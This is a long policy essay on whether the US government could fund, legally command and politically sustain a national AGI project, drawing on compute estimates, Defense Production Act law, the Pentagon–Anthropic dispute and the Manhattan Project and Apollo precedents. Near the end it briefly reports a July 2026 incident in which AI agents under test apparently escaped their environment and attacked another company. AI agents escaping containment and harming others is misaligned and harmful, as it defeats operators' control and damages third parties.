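An AGI project on Apollo's scale would cost about $244 billion a year, and no president could fund it without Congress. A president acting alone could move the project's orders for chips and power equipment ahead of everyone else's, but would probably lose in court if he seized a laboratory. Neither the president nor Congress has a practical way to make researchers invent things.

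### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how much compute a national project could gather. They imagine the US government starting a project that pools private companies' computers and spends the same share of GDP on compute as the country once spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA cost about 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. Chessen and Martell's figure for Apollo is half that, probably because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending in its most expensive year.

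Berg and Ho estimate how large a training run $244 billion a year could buy. They assume three years of spending, with four-fifths of the money going to hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, a dollar bought about 22 billion operations per second. They expect that number to rise by 30 percent a year, so three years of purchases would provide 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year alone. The project would then run all the chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Finally, they double the result because calculating with less precise numbers is faster.

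0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho describe this as about 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4, though by their own figure for GPT-4 it is nearer 6,000 times. They also make a second estimate from Nvidia's expected US sales, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, is between the two estimates and about 500 times the largest training run when they wrote.

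Those 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average (5.7) and slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant (about 7.1). Berg and Ho do not think electricity would hold a government project back, even though power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. The industry already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, much of it for data centres, and Berg and Ho estimate that enough gas-fired generation for the project might cost only $8 billion. That is so much less than the cost of the chips that the government could pay a large premium to have it built faster.

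Berg and Ho think a national project could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, a gain of about two years. An earlier Epoch report had examined whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year and reach that level by the end of the decade. About a year of the gain would come just from pooling the country's AI chips under one organisation, which would then have four or five times as much compute as the largest existing developer. At fourfold annual growth, an increase of that size takes about a year.

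Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict such a project, and they assume ample investment and political support. They mostly leave out how the project's own demand would affect chip prices, and they acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money does little to shorten them. Berg and Ho suspect that these experiments are partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

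### An Apollo-sized budget in 2026

An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year now looks modest. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), or about 2.4 percent of US GDP on Berg and Ho's numbers. The project would take three years to spend that much. The comparison is rough, because the companies build all over the world and some of the money buys warehouses, offices and computers that serve customers instead of training models. But even if only half of the spending counts, it is still well above the project's annual budget.

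Berg and Ho partly anticipated this. They noted that $244 billion a year was in line with what American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. Much of the advantage of the project they estimated therefore comes from putting everyone's chips in one place.

If the government bought its own chips and the four companies carried on as before, it would be one of five large buyers. It would spend about a third more than the average company of the four, and might train a somewhat larger model than any of them. Matching all four together would take three Apollo-sized budgets. The government would also be bidding for the same chips from the same few factories, so some of its money would only raise prices. It could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, but the companies would then wait longer for their own chips, so the project would in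 effect be pooling compute.

Delay has also reduced the two-year gain. Berg and Ho's project starts buying in 2025, so one that started in 2027 on the same schedule would do its big training run around the end of 2029. With two more years of chip improvements, that run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but by then the companies might be doing runs nearly that large through ordinary growth.

A project that pools existing compute might need less new money, and whoever controlled all of it would have several times as much compute as any one company does now. But the computers are already in use, so pooling them would still be expensive if the government paid their owners properly. Berg and Ho write off hardware evenly over four years. At that rate, borrowing what the four companies planned to buy in 2026 would cost about $180 billion a year, or about $50 billion for a single 100-day run, before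 any payment for lost business. This estimate is rough because buildings last longer than chips and the companies also own equipment from earlier years.

Buying a laboratory is a different kind of expense, because the government pays once and owns something it could later sell. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026. That is more than three years of a Manhattan-sized budget, or about a year and a half of an Apollo-sized one. The government would get the model weights and the business, but laboratories rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the government would have to keep paying that rent.

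### What a president could do without Congress

| Route | What the project would get | Who has to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Money | Congress | Usually lasts a year |
| Contract | Work from a willing company | The executive branch, with money from Congress | The company can refuse |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | First call on chips, equipment and services | The president | The act expires unless Congress renews it |
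| Defense Production Act, Title III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply | The president for small sums, Congress for large ones | A small fund |
| Purchase of a company | Weights, premises and contracts | Congress, for the money, and the owners | Price |
| Seizure | Data centres and weights | Congress, with few exceptions | Compensation |

Congress can fund the project through an ordinary appropriation, which needs some votes from the minority party in the Senate, or through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills that lets the majority act alone. Republicans used reconciliation in July 2025 to set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), they wrote no further directions into the law because these might have broken the budget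 rules. If one party funded an AGI project this way, the money might, for the same reason, come without an oversight board or any duty to report safety results. Congress would have to pass those separately, with votes from the other party.

Either way, the sum would be hard to hide in the budget. The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding for the 2027 fiscal year, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and an Apollo-sized project would cost more than a fifth of that.

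Existing money may not help much either. Since the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, the government has run on a stopgap funding act, which passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. The act lasts until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*, says the Defense Department may not use the act's money to start new programmes or enter multiyear contracts unless the act makes an exception. The China commission's plan relies on multiyear contracts, so the Pentagon could not begin it with these funds.

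The Defense Production Act gives a president more freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, to put government orders first under Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably qualify. The act also protects suppliers from claims for damages when they obey such an order, so the customers whose orders are delayed would bear much of the cost.

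Title VII might help if the laboratories wanted to combine. It lets the government set up voluntary agreements within an industry, and it gives companies that follow one a defence against antitrust suits. Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger would need something like this.

The act cannot pay for the project, however. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies, but the fund behind it may carry over only $750 million from one year to the next. Congress must pass a law to allow purchases and subsidies above $50 million for any one shortage, although a president can waive some of the rules in an emergency. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, but most of the big items were for goods such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. The whole request would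 cover only an eighth of one year of spending on the scale of Apollo.

Congress also has to keep renewing the act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to September 2026. A clause in the stopgap act, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), then moved the expiry date to 11 December. A project that depended on these powers could therefore lose them during a training run because Congress failed to agree on an unrelated issue.

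In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years and narrow Title I. A president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That might not restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The bill's time limit would matter more. As now written, it would let a president control the civilian distribution of a material for one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that national defence required it. A project could then take all the advanced chips, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, for about 18 months. The bill would also loosen Title III by letting the fund carry over $2 billion and by removing the need for an act of Congress to approve large purchases.

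The unanimous committee vote shows that the act still has support in both parties, but presidents have made it more partisan by defining defence more broadly. Some members of Congress objected when the Biden administration used it for clean energy. In October 2026, just before the midterm elections, the Trump administration put $42 million from the fund into a gas pipeline to New York, and Roll Call notes that a Republican congressman in a close race joined the announcement. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries. An AGI project that relied on the act would face the same objections.

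### Seizure and compensation

The main precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as a guide. He wrote that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authority, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its will.

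Two statutes did allow some seizures in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense points out, so Berg and Ho are wrong to say that the government can use the act to requisition the means of generating energy. The government could use the act to put its own orders for electricity first, but not to seize power stations.

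The other statute, the draft law of 1948, lets the government take over a plant that refuses to fill an order for goods Congress has authorised for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so a president who used it against an AI laboratory would have to persuade a court that a model is the sort of goods it covers, and that Congress had authorised the purchase. That argument would be more likely to succeed during a war with China, when judges might also be slower to intervene.

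Congress could pass a law allowing the government to seize a laboratory, but the government would still have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means its market value. This also applies to temporary seizures. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner deserved payment for the customers it had lost as well as for the use of the building. A cloud company could make the same claim if the government took over its computers for a year, and the compensation could be much larger because its customers are worth far more.

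The need to compensate owners is also why a president cannot safely seize a laboratory before getting Congress's approval. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorise one. A president who took a laboratory without an appropriation would leave the next Congress, possibly controlled by the other party, with a bill for hundreds of billions of dollars.

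### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has come closest to testing these powers on a frontier laboratory in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts forbade the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the term.

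Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused. An Associated Press explainer in The Durango Herald reported that some experts considered this use unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legal answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides. Ordering more of a product that a company already sells is routine under the act. Ordering the product on terms the company has never offered is harder to justify, and ordering the company to design and train something new, as an AGI project would need, is harder still.

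The threat also drew criticism from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The House committee's unanimous vote seven weeks later suggests that the consensus still held, although the bill the committee approved would limit Title I.

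Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, with a six-month transition. The designation was odd after the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, because that law is for things the military cannot do without, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation political theatre and expected the courts to strike it down.

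They were half right. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system, and permanently blocked the designation made under it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the second, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court found the California case different but did not reject that decision, so both rulings can stand.

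The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

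On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

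Even a final victory for the Pentagon would give an AGI project little useful legal authority. It would confirm that the government can refuse to buy from a company and require its contractors to do the same, which might frighten other laboratories into accepting its terms. It would not establish that the government can make a company build something. The court also thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse certain military tasks. The government would have more reason to fear this if it forced an unwilling laboratory to build a far more powerful model.

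### Why staff are different

If the government took control of a laboratory's data centres, the researchers could still resign. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and American courts have long refused to order employees to carry out a contract for personal services, even one they signed willingly. The strongest staffing power in the Defense Production Act is to form a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

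Congress could try conscription, which the Supreme Court does not regard as involuntary servitude. The United States drafted doctors during the Korean War. But a doctor's work is fairly easy to check, whereas a manager may not be able to tell whether a reluctant researcher has run out of ideas or is withholding them. A draft would also miss many of the foreign-born researchers the project needed, because those on temporary work visas could go home.

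The staff can also act together. OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back in 2023 after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A government that took over a laboratory against its employees' wishes would get the current model's weights but might lose the people who could train the next one. This risk favours the partnerships described earlier, in which researchers keep their employers and their pay. It also gives the companies considerable bargaining power over the terms.

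## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo gain and keep political support?

The Manhattan Project got its money because almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for, whereas Congress funded Apollo in response to the Soviet Union putting a man in orbit. Neither project had to win over a sceptical public first, and neither kept its original form of support for long. The Army handed the bomb programme to a civilian commission within 17 months of Hiroshima, and NASA's budget began to shrink four years before the first moon landing. The commission, which Congress created in 1946 and oversaw through a joint committee of both houses, was the most durable product of the two projects.

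### Paying for the bomb in secret

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on an atomic bomb in January 1942 and, on 28 December, approved the huge plants that would make its fuel. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the report behind the December decision itemised about $500 million, roughly a quarter of what the government eventually spent. An earlier estimate was $148 million. Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts the total cost for 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

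Congress funded the Manhattan Project without ever voting on a bomb. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained to Secretary Henry Stimson how this was done. The money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and from a general fund for "expediting production". When the War Department needed more, Patterson or General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told a House subcommittee in closed session that a secret project made the large sums necessary. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

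A few members of Congress learned more. Stimson met the House leaders of both parties in February 1944 and Senate leaders that June. Accounts differ on how much he told them. Stine, drawing partly on the memoirs of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, writes that the leaders gave it a "blank check" while knowing nothing about it. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, which also draws on Groves, reports that they knew how important the project was, hid the money in larger bills and told colleagues not to ask about it.

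By early 1945, the project was becoming hard to keep secret from Congress. It employed about 120,000 people, and members were hearing complaints from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending had planned to visit the plutonium plant in Washington state, but the War Department refused to let it in, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Under Secretary Robert Patterson wrote of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. He had the most trouble with Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, who felt obliged to find out what the money was buying and threatened to demand an investigation.

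Patterson met Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, and told them that he himself did not know the nature of the project. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel how much the project had spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this and also proposed letting a few trusted members tour the main sites. Engel and four colleagues visited the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that May, three months before the first bomb fell. If the work had taken another year or two, the War Department would probably have had to tell Congress much more.

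The Manhattan Project kept political support mainly because of the war. Stine points out that Roosevelt and Congress could be confident of public support for the war, and the project was part of it. The war also made the project's cost easier to hide, because the government was spending so much on everything else that the project took about 1 percent of federal spending at its peak. A project costing the same share of GDP today, $122 billion a year, would take about 1.7 percent of a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion.

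### Civilian or military control

The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public, and Congress had to decide who would own the technology in peacetime. The War Department already had a bill, which two Democrats, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, introduced in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed military officers to serve in either role, and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the public generally sided with them. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, held the bill up in the Senate, and President Truman withdrew his support.

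Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement in December. His bill put atomic energy under a full-time commission of five civilians, who would also have custody of the weapons. Groves opposed the bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought it was weak on security, wanted a larger military presence, and argued that more eminent people would serve if the job were part-time.

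In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told senators that a British physicist had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Conservatives in Congress then turned the bill's section on spreading information into one on controlling it. The new text made everything about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, even if the person who worked it out had never seen a government file. An amendment from Vandenberg added a military committee to advise the commission.

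The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote, and the House passed its own version 265–79 on 20 July. The House wanted a military seat on the commission, but Time reported that senators led by Vandenberg insisted on an all-civilian body and the House gave in. The House had also voted 99–94 to remove a clause on sharing industrial information with other countries, according to *Industrial Uses* (1946), a wire report in the Evening Star. A Republican opponent of the clause had called it an advance promise to give away industrial secrets. Truman signed the act on 1 August.

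The Senate provides better evidence than the House total that the act was bipartisan. Democrats held 244 House seats, according to ProQuest's *79th Congress*, and small parties held two, so as few as 19 of the 189 Republicans could have voted for it. In the Senate, a Republican had blocked the Army's bill, written one of the main compromises and led the resistance to the House. Another Republican, Eugene Millikin of Colorado, spent 90 minutes in the final negotiations defending strict limits on private patents. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition?*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, presents this as an oilman's plot against a competitor. But it also quotes Byron Miller, one of the law's drafters, who wrote that Millikin had concluded the limits protected the public interest in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense".

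Atomic energy was so new that neither party had a position on it to defend. The first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* states that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined". The dispute over civilian control divided both parties, so people on each side could compromise without giving the other party a victory. The scientists got a civilian commission, and conservatives got tight secrecy and a say for the military.

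The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went through it, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". By 1947, members of the minority party had a legal right to far more information than the list of road spending that Engel had struggled to get in 1945.

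### How long the settlement lasted

The new arrangement faced a change of majority in Congress almost at once. Republicans won both houses in November 1946, and the commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, just before the new Congress was seated. Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican from Iowa, replaced McMahon as the joint committee's chairman. Some Republicans, including their Senate leader Robert Taft, tried to stop David Lilienthal, a prominent New Dealer, from becoming the commission's first chairman. Vandenberg backed him, and the Senate confirmed him 50–31. When Democrats won Congress back in 1948, McMahon became the joint committee's chairman again and the structure stayed the same.

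The government's monopoly on atomic energy lasted eight years, and the subject was easier to keep out of party politics while nobody could make money from it. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted companies to build and own reactors, which reopened an old dispute between the parties over public and private electricity. The House passed the bill 231–154 and the Senate 57–28. The Senate then voted 41–48 against the version negotiated with the House (Voteview, 83rd Congress, Senate Vote 242) before accepting a revised one.

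Agreement on the commission's budget lasted much longer. The House approved its appropriations 352–1 in 1965 and authorised its funds 406–3 in 1969, according to Voteview's 1965 and 1969 records. These margins partly reflected weak scrutiny. The members who knew the most about nuclear power tended to be enthusiastic about it, and most of their colleagues could not see the secret papers. During the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that the commission, which also promoted reactors, was too lax about radiation and reactor safety. Congress voted in 1974 to split the commission's research from its regulation, and it abolished the joint committee in 1977, after 31 years.

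### The vote for the moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within a week an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs, and President Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project that the United States could win. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. He put the cost at $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over five years, and told members it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway.

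Congress hardly debated Apollo. The Senate passed NASA's authorisation without a recorded vote, and in July the House approved the final version 354–59. The historian Roger Launius, then at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, attributes the decision to pursue Apollo to the crises of the early Cold War, in which spaceflight substituted for military confrontation. In a taped private meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point was to beat the Soviets.

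The consensus weakened as costs rose. By 1963 Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's Republican predecessor, was calling anyone who would spend $40 billion on a moon race "nuts". Scientific American describes unease among Democrats who wanted the money for social problems and Republicans who wanted a smaller government. That year Congress cut Kennedy's request for NASA from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion. Many members supported Apollo as a race against the Soviet Union and had no interest in a shared expedition, so when Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the two countries go to the moon together, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional approval.

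Kennedy's assassination that November helped Apollo. Johnson had championed the programme from the start, and few members of Congress wanted to abandon a murdered president's goal. The table shows NASA's appropriations in nominal dollars. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the first landing, in July 1969, falls in fiscal year 1970.

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget, $ billion | Events during the year |
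|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0 | Gagarin's flight; Kennedy's request |
| 1962 | 1.8 | John Glenn orbits the Earth |
| 1963 | 3.7 | Last Mercury flight |
| 1964 | 5.1 | Kennedy's assassination |
| 1965 | 5.3 | First crewed Gemini flights |
| 1966 | 5.2 | First docking in orbit |
| 1967 | 5.0 | Fire kills three Apollo astronauts |
| 1968 | 4.6 | First flight of the Saturn V moon rocket |
| 1969 | 4.0 | Apollo 8 orbits the moon |
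| 1970 | 3.7 | First landing; Apollo 13 accident |
| 1971 | 3.3 | NASA cancels two landings |
| 1972 | 3.3 | Apollo 15 and 16 |
| 1973 | 3.4 | Last landing |

Adjusted for inflation, NASA's 1973 budget was about half its 1965 budget. Some of the decline was natural, because by 1967 NASA had done most of the work of developing the rockets and spacecraft, which was the most expensive part. But NASA had hoped to move on to space stations and Mars, and neither Johnson nor Nixon would pay for that.

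### Apollo was not popular at the time

Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that the public was mostly not enthusiastic about Apollo, though people who want a new national project often assume it was. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In the polls he collected on whether Apollo was worth its cost, a majority said yes only in July 1969, the month of the landing, when 53 percent did.

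Opinion was more evenly split when pollsters asked about the goal without mentioning the price. A Harris poll in 1967 found 46 percent against a moon landing and 43 percent for it, according to HuffPost. HuffPost also reports that in 1965, 57 percent would rather have spent the money on desalinating seawater. In the summer of that year, a third of Americans wanted to cut NASA's budget and 16 percent wanted to raise it. Most of the others were presumably content to leave it alone, and this weak support was enough for Congress.

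The landing did not win people over for long. In April 1970, nine months afterwards, a Harris poll asked whether the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 39 percent said yes and 56 percent no, according to The New Atlantis. Majorities began to look back on Apollo with approval only in the 1980s, too late to help the program. Today human spaceflight is popular in both parties. Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*, reports a 2026 Ipsos poll in which 62 percent considered it worth the cost, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

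### Jobs, and the end of the landings

Contracts gave members of Congress a reason to support Apollo regardless of the polls. At least four-fifths of NASA's money went to companies and universities, and about 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V in Louisiana, North American built the command module in California, and Grumman built the lunar lander on Long Island. NASA designed rockets in Alabama, tested engines in Mississippi and launched rockets from Florida. It put its new centre for human spaceflight in Houston, the home city of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that set NASA's budget. Vice President Johnson was also from Texas.

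However, California received by far the most money, and members of Congress from the Midwest complained that their states got little. In the mid-1960s Congress began asking NASA, in its authorisation acts, to consider geography when handing out research funds. The jobs were also temporary. Employment peaked around 1965 and had fallen by about half by the time Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon, so the group with the most to lose from cuts was shrinking just as NASA needed its help.

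The programme was cut back in stages. In August 1968, before any crew had flown to the moon, Webb stopped production of the Saturn V at the 15 rockets already on order. In January 1970 NASA cancelled Apollo 20 to free its rocket for launching Skylab, the agency's first space station. That September it cancelled two more landings to save money. Some NASA managers were glad to fly fewer missions, because Apollo 13 had nearly killed its crew in April. Nixon considered cancelling the last two flights too, but his deputy budget director, Caspar Weinberger, argued that this would suggest America's best years were over.

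The simplest reason for the cuts to Apollo was that it had achieved its purpose, though Vietnam and inflation also strained the budget. Kennedy had promised one landing by 1970. Once Armstrong was home and the Soviet Union was clearly not about to follow, NASA had to justify each further trip on scientific grounds, and few voters had supported the programme for its science.

### How well the comparison fits AGI

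Stine's report compares the costs, in 2008 dollars, of the Manhattan Project, Apollo, and the government's research on energy technology after the 1973 oil shock. People sometimes forget the energy research because it had no single triumph.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Energy research, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
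| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

(The Apollo column leaves out the rest of NASA's spending.)

Energy research cost more than Apollo in total, yet Stine reports that people generally regard it as less successful. She attributes this partly to the bomb and the moon landing each having one clear aim, whereas energy research was supposed to make energy cheap, clean and secure at once. The government was also the only customer for a bomb or a moon rocket, but new energy technology had to sell in an ordinary market. AGI shares both difficulties, so a national AGI project might have more in common with the energy programmes than with the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

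The next table compares the political conditions at the start of each project.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | National AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A working bomb | A man on the moon and home again by 1970 | Disputed |
| State monopoly | Yes, and by law from 1946 | In practice, since nobody else would pay | No; companies own the leading models |
| Common enemy | Germany and Japan | Soviet Union | China, though many people also fear the technology itself |
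| Secrecy | Nearly complete until August 1945 | Little | Possible for research, but not for large data centres |
| Private industry | Contractors with no atomic business to protect | Contractors with no other buyer for a moon rocket | Rich companies with customers, investors and competing products |

Without an agreed finish line, supporters cannot easily show that the project is on schedule, and opponents can say it has already succeeded and should stop. The project could set its own target, such as a particular scientific task or a safety standard, but it might meet a narrow target long before AGI, and a vague one would not help.

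The largest political difference between the atomic project and an AGI project is the position of private industry. DuPont built the plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents, partly because its managers did not want to be called merchants of death. In 1946 Congress could give the government a monopoly over atomic energy without taking away anyone's business. Millikin's argument that taxpayers had paid for the whole field and should own the results could appeal to conservatives. It would be much harder to make that argument about AI, because private investors have paid for most of the recent work.

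Secrecy is the part of the Manhattan Project least worth copying. While Patterson was refusing to tell Engel what the project was for, Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos were passing its designs to Moscow. The policy kept Congress uninformed but did not stop Soviet espionage. An AGI project would have good reasons to protect its model weights and research, but those reasons would not justify hiding its budget or purpose from Congress.

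### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the Manhattan Project comparison misleads policymakers. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the online journal War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) accepts that the comparison highlights the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person. But voters choose the president who can order a nuclear launch, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors. She also contrasts the way governments guard warheads with the way companies sell AI models to as many customers as possible. Her example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

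She concludes that the country needs oversight and rules for every company, and time for the government to deal with the dangers. Supporters of a national project could use most of her evidence themselves, because private ownership and mass distribution are what they want the government to change. Her point about safety is harder for them to use, because a state-owned model could still escape from its operators, and the government's long record of guarding bombs is no guide to preventing this.

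The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a different complaint in *Against historic normalization*. He argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories that ended tolerably. Anyone who compares AI to the nuclear arms race knows that the world has survived that race so far, and may take comfort from this without noticing.

The best replies use the comparison for something narrower than a blueprint. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, written before Gibbons's essay, borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one on purpose, but each can raise the risk of an accident. The image describes how rivals behave under a shared danger, whether they are companies or governments. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the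 bomb to study motives. He calls it perhaps the only precedent that can explain why people keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. He finds that the physicists' reasons sound eerily like those of AI developers today, but grants that events may turn out differently.

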